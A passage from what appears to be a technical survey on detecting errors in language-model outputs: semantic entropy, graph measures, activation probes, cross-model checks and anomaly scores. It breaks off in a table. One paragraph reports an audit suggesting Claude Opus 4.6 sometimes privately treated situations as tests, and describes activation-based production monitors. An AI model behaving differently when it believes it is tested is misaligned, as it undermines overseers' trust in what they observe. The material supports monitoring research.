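Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. Graph measures, introduced in *Generating with Confidence* (2023), allow partial agreement. Each of the $m$ answers is a point in a network, and the weight $w_{ij}$ between two answers is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. Deg, short for degree, is 1 minus the average weight:

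$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

EigV, the sum of eigenvalues, estimates how many separate meanings the network contains. If $W$ is the matrix of weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the normalised graph Laplacian is $L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$. With $\lambda_k$ for its eigenvalues,

$$U_{\mathrm{EigV}} = \sum_{k} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

If every weight is 0 or 1, each group of equivalent answers contributes one eigenvalue of 0, so EigV equals the number of groups.

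| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy (nats) | Deg | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 |
| All different | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 |

In this idealised case, EigV gives the same score to one dominant answer with two stray ones and to a much more even split. Real entailment probabilities usually lie between 0 and 1, which makes both measures continuous. Deg also scores each answer by the average of its weights, which gives the 0.6 for Vienna and the 0.1 for Graz. Deg and EigV did best overall among the 21 methods that Ou and colleagues compared.

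### Splitting long answers into claims

A one-paragraph biography may contain seven claims, and two samples of it will differ in many harmless ways. Regenerating it sentence by sentence still produces harmless differences, because one sample may describe the person's family where another describes their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore converted each claim into questions.

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the answer.
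2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, the monitor computes the semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The method was tested on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. Of their 150 claims, 45 were false. The method ranked the claims by how likely they were to be true, and did so better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it needs 18 short answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography, not counting the entailment tests. Writing the questions was the weakest step, since some did not address the main point of the claim.

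Another approach, which takes less computation, is to sample the whole answer about ten times and check which samples support each claim. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) links each claim to the samples that entail it and scores the claim by how well connected it is in the resulting network. On 7,407 claims, about a quarter of them false, this method had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.86 for Gemini 3 Flash. Discrete semantic entropy, adapted to the same task, had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85.

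Counting how many samples support a claim penalises true details that most samples leave out. A monitor can reduce this problem by recording whether each sample contradicts the claim or just doesn't mention it.

### How many samples, and at what temperature

Zhao and colleagues found that for short answers, the gains from adding samples slowed at about five, though going up to ten could still help. For long answers, nine or ten samples worked best, and more sometimes made the scores worse by bringing in irrelevant content.

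A small sample can miss disagreement between a model's answers. If a model departs from its usual answer in 20% of runs, the chance that every sample gives the usual answer, so that the entropy is 0, is 33% with 5 samples, 11% with 10 and 4% with 15.

Temperature also affects how much the samples vary. The system divides the raw token scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature favours the most probable token. Suppose two answers differ in a single token, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012. Ten samples then all give the more probable answer 88% of the time, compared with 35% at a temperature of 1. Near 0, the samples hardly vary and the signal disappears. An application that answers at a low temperature should therefore draw its extra samples at a higher one, and keep that setting fixed, because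 changing it shifts every disagreement score.

Ten extra samples can cost about ten times as much as the answer the user reads, and more if the model reasons at length each time. The system can run them in parallel, in which case the delay is roughly the time taken by the slowest sample plus the comparisons. Grouping ten answers by meaning takes between 18 one-way entailment tests, if they all mean the same thing, and 90, if they all differ. Deg and EigV always need 90 because they use every pair.

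Several shortcuts reduce the computation needed. If the answers are labels, numbers or dates, the monitor can put them in a standard format and compare them as text. Some versions of Deg and EigV use word overlap instead of entailment, though they treat paraphrases as partial disagreement. Sampling can also stop as soon as the answers reach a consensus. In a simulation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), such a rule used 60% fewer samples than a fixed 50, and the majority answers were wrong just as often. A small classifier can also estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single run.

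A monitor could also draw extra samples only when a signal that takes less compute has flagged the first answer. This saves the most compute, but sampling can't catch errors that the first signal missed.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Disagreement can reveal only errors that vary between samples. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw might have produced a different answer. They explicitly excluded errors that a model has learned from false training data.

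In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a testable definition of the excluded kind of error. When a model's answer under greedy decoding was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they called it a self-consistent error. Agreement is fairly likely at 0.5, so some of these wrong answers would probably have varied at a temperature of 1.

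How often a model repeats the same error across samples depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports a pilot study in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. This underestimates repeated errors because it leaves out those that the model phrased in different ways.

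Ding found much more agreement on wrong answers in a larger test with harder questions. In that test, 53 people on a graduate course drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question they ran. One question set was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. On it, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model was wrong in 52% of all cases, so about seven in ten of its errors came with high agreement. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, and just under half of its errors came with high agreement. A multiple-choice test probably exaggerates the problem, since there are only three wrong answers to agree on.

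The share of errors that repeat across samples seems to grow with model size. Tan and colleagues measured how often nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters made these self-consistent errors and how often they made errors that varied between samples. The varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while the self-consistent ones were about as frequent or slightly more so.

They also tested how well existing signals detect each kind. The table gives the average AUROC over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. A probe here is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input.

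| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance on self-consistent errors because these errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary a little. The definition guarantees this result but not the drops in performance for token probability and P(True), so those drops are more informative. They show that adding another low-compute signal from the same model recovers only some of what sampling misses.

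AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so one can estimate the overall score from the mix of errors. Semantic entropy's overall AUROC would be about 0.83 if 12% of errors are self-consistent, and about 0.67 if half are. A monitor that worked well on one model may therefore do worse on a more accurate successor, because most of the errors the new model avoids are ones that sampling could have caught.

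### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, an early mistake can also make samples of later sentences agree on further mistakes. Suppose a biography names the wrong university, and the next sentence names a professor who taught the person there. Every sample of the second sentence starts from text that contains the wrong university, so the samples may well agree on a professor from that university.

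Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this snowballing in long answers from four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using web searches to check the claims. For the 8-billion model, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported. After an unsupported claim, the rate was 1.71 times as high, or about 50%. For the smallest model, the ratio was only 1.08. Differences in difficulty between subjects would also produce runs of errors, but the pattern remained when Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

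Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also far more of these later claims (10,900) than first ones (2,858). A threshold that catches the start of a run could therefore miss most of the errors in it. The test doesn't show how much worse entropy becomes at ranking unsupported claims above true ones, because entropy may also fall on true claims later in an answer.

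When a claim is flagged, an operator can also distrust the claims after it, even if their own scores are low. Checking each claim with a fresh question that leaves out the rest of the answer may also help. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies includes the text written so far in the prompt, so it would carry an early error into every later check.

### Rewording the question

Some errors recur across samples because of how the question is worded. Methods such as SAC³, SPUQ and Self-Detection therefore vary the wording as well as the random draw. For example, a model might say a bridge opened in 1912 when asked for the year, but give an age that implies 1913 when asked how old it is. Sampling only one wording would miss this disagreement.

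Changing the order of the options is a similar check for multiple-choice questions. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in every order for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for only 35%. GPT-4.1 mini also chose option D only about 16% of the time, whatever D contained. Some of the agreement between samples in the original order was therefore agreement on a letter rather than on the content of the answer.

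Other errors persist when the prompt is reworded. The people who sampled GPT-4.1 for Ding each wrote their own prompts around the same questions. The model was confidently wrong on half of the GPQA questions for at least one person and on 28% for everyone who ran them, so more than half of these errors persisted across the prompts tried. Only two or three people ran each question on average, so further prompts would probably have exposed some of the persistent errors.

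Rewording a question also adds false alarms, because a paraphrase can change the question's meaning. The monitor should check that the versions are equivalent or, for common questions, use paraphrases that a person has approved.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not have learned the same error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the rest, at least some of Llama's answers would have differed from Qwen's, although Llama is also five times as large and has often learned more.

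The most direct check is to sample answers from both models and compare them, but this takes 10 to 20 extra answers per question. Tan and colleagues instead passed the finished answer through the second model once and trained a probe on its activations. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.874. Combining it with a probe on the original model raised this only to 0.879. The method should therefore also work for someone who uses a closed model, as long as they can run an open one and have labelled answers for training.

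How much a second model helps depends on its accuracy and on whether its errors coincide with those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simple case in which two models each judge whether a claim is true. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept a false claim is

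$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the main model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims, and the checker would catch 95% of the main model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 for the text outputs of 15 open models. If the two models' errors had that correlation, both would accept 2.1%, and the checker would catch 79%.

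Taking the checker from a different model family, as is usually advised, made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted in tests that read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, that share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation between the models fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate checker matters more than choosing one from a different family.

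Models from different companies probably share errors because they learn from much of the same public text. A misconception that is common on the web can enter all of them, and a developer who trains on another model's output may copy its mistakes directly. Several studies have found the overlap that this would produce:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same answer when both were wrong, especially if both were accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.
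- In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.
- Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases. Given how often each model picks each letter, chance would produce 38%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

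None of these studies isolates training data as the cause. Models may also favor the same option letters, and some of the "wrong" answers may be right, because answer keys sometimes contain mistakes. The figures are also compatible with the 9.6% overlap between Qwen and Llama, because that percentage includes all the questions Llama got right, whereas these studies look only at questions both models got wrong.

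Multiple-choice tests can also make a pool of models look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked models 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. With the options, at least one model was right on each question. Without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79, probably because the models could no longer guess correctly from a list. Models that are all wrong may still give different answers, which a monitor would detect, but a majority vote among them would still be wrong. Chen also found that votes among three models were on average less accurate than the best of the three.

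Contradictory answers can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both do so, they share an error. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, this check revealed 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text outputs. It misses every case in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a model that has thoroughly learned the wrong answer would.

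### Training a model to vary its answers

Someone who can retrain the model can also train it to vary its answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on several wordings of each correct answer, then trained them to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones. The idea is that such a model's answers will differ only in wording when it has learned the correct answer, but also in meaning when it hasn't.

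Semantic entropy's average AUROC over three question sets rose from 0.71 to 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers raised it to 0.74, so about half of the gain came from the extra emphasis on variety. The training works by making some repeated errors vary between samples. If the model gives one wrong answer nearly all of the probability, the training may change only how that answer is worded.

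## Predicting errors from the model's internal activations

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can read its activations as well as its output. In Llama-3.3-70B, each of the 80 layers produces a vector of 8,192 numbers for every token. Nobody knows in advance which of these numbers vary with the chance of error, so a monitor has to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The simplest such monitor is a linear probe, a classifier small enough to train in minutes once the activations are saved.

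### How to build a linear probe

1. Collect answers. Have the model answer several thousand questions of the kind it will meet in use.
2. Label each answer $y = 1$ if it is wrong and $y = 0$ if it is right.
3. Run each question and answer through the model and save the vector $\mathbf{h}$ at one chosen layer and token. Researchers call this vector the hidden state.
4. Fit a logistic classifier to the saved vectors:

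$$p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in $\mathbf{h}$, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting sets both to minimise the average of $-[\,y \log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)\,]$ over the labelled answers. If the weighted sum plus $b$ is 2, the probe's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong is 88%; if it is −2, the estimate is 12%. With 8,192 weights, a probe can fit a few thousand answers partly by chance, so only its score on answers not used for fitting shows how well it predicts errors.

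The best layer for a probe is usually in the second half of the network. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that AUROC rose from 0.741 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.898 at 85%. The best layer varies with the model and the questions, so several are worth trying. Probes commonly read the last token of the answer, but they can also read each token separately to identify the doubtful word.

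### Flagging invented names and dates as the model writes

Scoring every token suits long answers, which may contain dozens of correct details and a few invented ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes to do this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their prompts asked for as many specific details as possible about medicine, law, history and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, such as people, places, dates and citations, and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be marked as an error.

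The probe reads the model's activations 95% of the way through its layers and gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits of a date. The probe runs while the model generates text and adds almost no computation.

For comparison, the researchers adapted semantic entropy to long answers by cutting the text off just before each entity, sampling ten short continuations and measuring how much these differed in meaning. They also trained a stronger probe with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers below the probe. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column shows the share of errors that the linear probe caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct items.

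| Test questions | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% |

The probes were not trained on medical dialogues or mathematics, which makes the results in those two rows more impressive. The TriviaQA scores are inflated because the test kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Asking the model whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination worked fairly well on trivia (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) but much less well on long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

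An AUROC of 0.87 still leaves an operator with many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 entities are wrong, the linear probe, at the setting in the table, flags 65 of them along with 90 correct ones, so most of its flags are mistaken.

The adapters raise the detection score but also change how the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without constraints lowered MMLU accuracy from 71% to 63%. Penalising departures from the original model's token probabilities restored accuracy to 71%, with almost no loss in detection.

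A simpler way to strengthen a probe is to replace the linear classifier with a small neural network. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report that this raised AUROC on LongFact from 0.90 to 0.95 for a Qwen model. But the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. Their accuracy figures are also identical to their AUROC figures, which suggests a reporting error.

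Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, with an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short answers. When probes trained on short answers were tested on long ones, the gap was about 0.10, and adding more short answers to the training data did not close it. Training on long answers therefore transfers better, but they take more work to label because every entity has to be searched for, whereas trivia questions come with an answer key.

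Obeso and colleagues also let a probe stop the model in mid-answer. If any token scored above a threshold, the system discarded the answer and declined the question. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a threshold of 0.5 changed Llama-3.3-70B's results as follows, per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| Declining on a flag | 10 | 9 | 81 |

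The probe removed about five sixths of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. About half of the remaining answers were still wrong, and for Qwen-2.5-7B the figure was 89%. The researchers consider this trade-off impractical for ordinary use.

### Reading the question before any answer exists

A probe can also predict whether the model will answer a question wrongly from the model's activations at the last token of the question. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) improved on the plain linear probe by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input, without changing the model itself. When the probes had access to the answer, this raised AUROC for Qwen3-32B from 0.76 to 0.87 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.84 on medical exam questions. PEP using only the question beat the plain probe using both question and answer in eight of nine combinations of model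 and question set.

A score computed from the model's activations before it answers lets a system send a hard question to a stronger model or a search tool without first generating an answer. But the score is the same whatever the model then writes, so it can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. It is best treated as an estimate of how hard the question is for this model.

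The method did poorly on unfamiliar questions. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of their three question sets and tested them on the third, the plain probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and the improved one between 0.52 and 0.63. A probe that does well on held-out questions from the same sets it was trained on may therefore be nearly useless on a new kind of request.

### Critics trained on internal states

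*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) introduces the Latent Critic, which writes a short diagnosis, whereas a probe returns only a number. The critic checks a model's calls to software tools for details that the user never gave. If someone asks for a flight to Sydney without naming a date and the model fills one in, the critic should write "ungrounded: date". The critic is an adapter that processes the same tokens as the model while the model writes the tool call. A special marker after the call then prompts the critic to write its diagnosis.

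The researchers trained it on 5,000 simulated conversations and compared it with a linear probe and a judge, a separate fine-tuned model given only the text. The table gives AUROC on held-out tasks like those in training and on tasks from a collection not used in training.

| | Qwen3-4B, familiar | Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, familiar | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
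| Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Judge that reads only the text | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Latent Critic | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The critic did best throughout, though the probe's task was slightly different because it excluded calls to the wrong tool. The critic's performance on unfamiliar tasks depended heavily on the model. On the Llama model it fell to 0.65, no better than the judge within the margin of error. The judge's strong results on Qwen are unsurprising, since the conversation shows whether the user named a date. For this kind of error, a customer of a closed model loses fairly little by training a judge instead.

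However, the adapter made the model's activations easier to read. On Qwen's unfamiliar tasks, a linear probe scored 0.92 on the altered activations, against 0.62 on the original activations. Ordinary probes may therefore transfer poorly partly because of how a model stores the information, and not only because the information is absent.

### Semantic entropy probes

Labels are the expensive part of training a probe, and in 2024 Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which don't need them. These probes predict semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. The developer samples several answers to each training question, calculates their semantic entropy and fits a probe to predict it from the activations of a single run. In use, the monitor needs only one run per question, but the probes were somewhat less accurate than sampling.

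Semantic entropy probes did worse in later tests. In the tool-calling experiment, one scored 0.55 on familiar tasks and 0.50 on unfamiliar ones. Sampling scored only 0.64 and 0.46, so the problem was largely that semantic entropy itself was a poor sign of error. Models tend to invent much the same value each time when a date is missing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found that these probes performed close to chance on both of their sets of freely written answers. Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss the same repeated errors as sampling, so it can only save money where sampling already works.

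### Truth, recall or familiarity

A probe learns to detect whatever separates wrong answers from right ones in its training data. That might be a signal of whether the answer is true, but it might equally be how obscure the subject is, how hard the question is, or the style of the dataset.

The best evidence that probes detect something like truth is that some work far from their training data. The entity probes, trained on names and dates, ranked solutions to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.86. Difficulty could explain part of this result. The test scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and longer solutions, which are probably wrong more often, have more tokens that could score high. Tan and colleagues' results on self-consistent errors are harder to explain away, because their probes reached 0.81 on errors that the models repeated in every sample.

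Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. They had two models complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted the wrong completions by how they arose. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago is drawing on a real association between him and the city, but the wrong one for this question. To separate these cases, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the token probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as driven by an association.

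| AUROC, LLaMA-3-8B | Errors without an association | Errors driven by an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The subject's page views, which can be counted without access to the model, identified plain guesses almost as well as the probe did. Much of a probe's success could therefore come from recognising obscure subjects. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least-viewed subjects and about 29% on the most-viewed. Users probably ask more often about famous subjects, so a benchmark full of obscure ones will overstate how well a probe works in practice.

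The choice of dataset can also inflate a probe's score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods and found that four of their six test collections placed the answer texts in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a baseline that only compared the wording of the right and wrong answers scored 0.98, so a probe with the same score may have learned only that difference in wording. On HaluBench, where models had written the answers freely, two kinds of supervised probe still scored about 0.91, while every method that used no labels scored near chance.

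All 22 methods, including the supervised probes, scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which tests whether supplied documents support an answer. The probes were trained on about 400 answers and tested on about 100, so they could easily have missed a weak signal. There is also no strong reason to expect activations to be as informative about support as about truth.

These results are consistent with the probe mostly detecting missing knowledge and also catching some learned errors. Its score of 0.69 on associated errors is too low to rely on, but token probability had no signal there at all. The higher figure from Tan and colleagues doesn't contradict this score, since an error can recur in every sample without coming from a strong association with the subject. Probes also seem to generalize better when their training data is broader. The entity probes, trained on long answers about many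 subjects, still worked on medical text, while probes trained on two narrow question sets failed on a third.

### Weights, versions and labels

An operator without access to a model's weights has to probe a second, open model as it reads the finished answer, as in the tests by Tan and colleagues. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when they probed the model that wrote the text. Larger detectors did better, as Mrykhin and Malykh also found. The second model's activations can't contain the first model's internal uncertainty signals, so these probes must partly compare the text with what the second model has learned, or recognise features that invented details share.

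A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of one model. An update may change what each position in the activation vector represents, so the operator has to fit the probe again. The operator can often reuse the old labelled texts by running them through the new model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on text written by Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own. The new model's errors will differ, however, so the refitted probe needs to be tested on them.

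The labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of Claude's entity labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of these and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

False flags of this kind can distort a probe's score as well as its training. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 entities are false, and that the annotator flags all of them, plus 15.8% of the 800 true ones. Then 126 of the 326 entities labelled as hallucinated are true, and a detector that was always right would get an AUROC of only 0.81. A probe could beat it only by also predicting the annotator's mistakes, for example by flagging obscure details whether or not they are true. If half the entities were false, the perfect detector would get 0.93. Checking a sample of labels by hand is the only way to tell how much of a probe's score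 comes from matching the annotator's mistakes.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only the property it was trained on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a text description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so it needs no labels. It doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its text.

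Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. One reason for using them is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

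These monitors are meant to catch unwanted behaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal, rather than factual errors such as a wrong date. For factual errors, they may have the same problem that Cheang and colleagues found with probes. If recalling a false association produces much the same activations as recalling a fact, accurate descriptions of those activations will also be similar.

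## Detecting anomalous outputs and shifts in traffic

An anomaly score needs only a record of normal operation, which is much easier to collect than the labelled answers a probe needs. Monitors use anomaly scores to find single odd answers, such as an English reply that breaks into Thai halfway through, and to detect changes in the whole stream of answers. If an assistant that usually refuses 4% of requests starts refusing 7%, something has probably changed, but no single refusal would reveal it.

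### Distance from normal data

The standard score for a single answer measures how far its activations lie from those of normal answers. The developer runs several thousand normal answers through the model and averages each answer's activation vectors over its tokens, which gives one vector $\mathbf{h}$ per answer. From these vectors the developer calculates the mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new answer is then

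$$\mathrm{MD}(\mathbf{h}) = (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol\mu)$$

Strictly speaking, this is the square of the distance, but it puts answers in the same order.

Suppose the vector has only two numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80, because the two numbers normally rise and fall together and the second point breaks that pattern. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, and $\Sigma$ has an inverse only if there are more normal answers than numbers in the vector, so developers often reduce the vectors to fewer numbers first.

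Some answers are far from the mean only because they would be unusual in any collection of text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, correct for this by subtracting the distance to general text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{MD}(\mathbf{h}) - \mathrm{MD}_0(\mathbf{h})$$

$\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the same formula with a mean and covariance computed from a broad collection, such as web pages. A positive relative distance suggests that the answer is closer to general text than to the system's normal answers.

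Both scores take little computation, but they require the model's activations. A customer of a closed model can apply the formulas to vectors from a separate embedding model, though the results below don't show how well that works.

### Unfamiliar text and wrong answers

Ren and colleagues tested the scores on a model they had trained to summarise BBC news. They first measured how well each score separated the model's summaries of BBC articles from its summaries of other texts. The table gives the AUROC for each score and, for comparison, for perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities.

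| Source of the other texts | Relative distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.998 | 0.91 |
| Casual chats | 0.998 | 0.85 |

The relative distance detected unfamiliar material almost perfectly. Perplexity did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model tended to give higher probabilities to its summaries of them than to its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

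People then rated the quality of 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. The next table uses Kendall's τ to show how closely the ranking by score matched the ranking by human rating. A τ of 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Relative distance | 0.05 | 0.39 |
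| Both, by adding their ranks | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Across all four sources, the relative distance was the better guide to summary quality, because it identified the kinds of document that the model summarised badly. But among BBC articles alone it was nearly useless, because how unusual a summary was had little to do with how good it was. An operator whose users mostly ask familiar questions faces the same problem.

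Later tests on general-purpose models were also discouraging. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 methods on three open models and four tasks, including short factual questions and answers based on supplied documents. The plain and relative distances were each among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that, because the same model generates both its right and wrong answers, there is no particular reason for the wrong ones to have unusual activations. For example, "The bridge opened in 1913" is an ordinary sentence even if the right year is 1912. The models tested were Llama 2 and an early Mistral, but this explanation would apply equally to newer ones.

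Another problem is that the formula treats normal answers as a single cluster, while *Rainproof* (2022) argues that generated text forms several. If a support assistant's billing answers form one cluster and its technical answers another, the mean lies between them, and a strange answer that falls there gets a low score. Fitting a separate mean and covariance to each kind of request should help.

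Averaging over the whole answer also hides detail. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far each token is, at each layer, from the tokens of answers known to be good. The method averages these distances over the answer to get one number per layer, then uses a linear regression trained to predict quality from those numbers and the answer's probability. It improved substantially on existing methods on eleven datasets. However, it needs labelled answers, which removes the main practical advantage of using distance and makes the method closer to a probe than to an anomaly score.

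A distance score is more useful for detecting requests the system wasn't built to handle than for finding errors in its usual work.

### Simple checks on each answer

Many faults leave marks that a few lines of code can find in the text alone.

| Indicator | How to check it | Fault it can reveal | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected script or language | Compare the answer's characters and language with the request's | Faulty token selection; an ignored language instruction | A translation or a foreign name |
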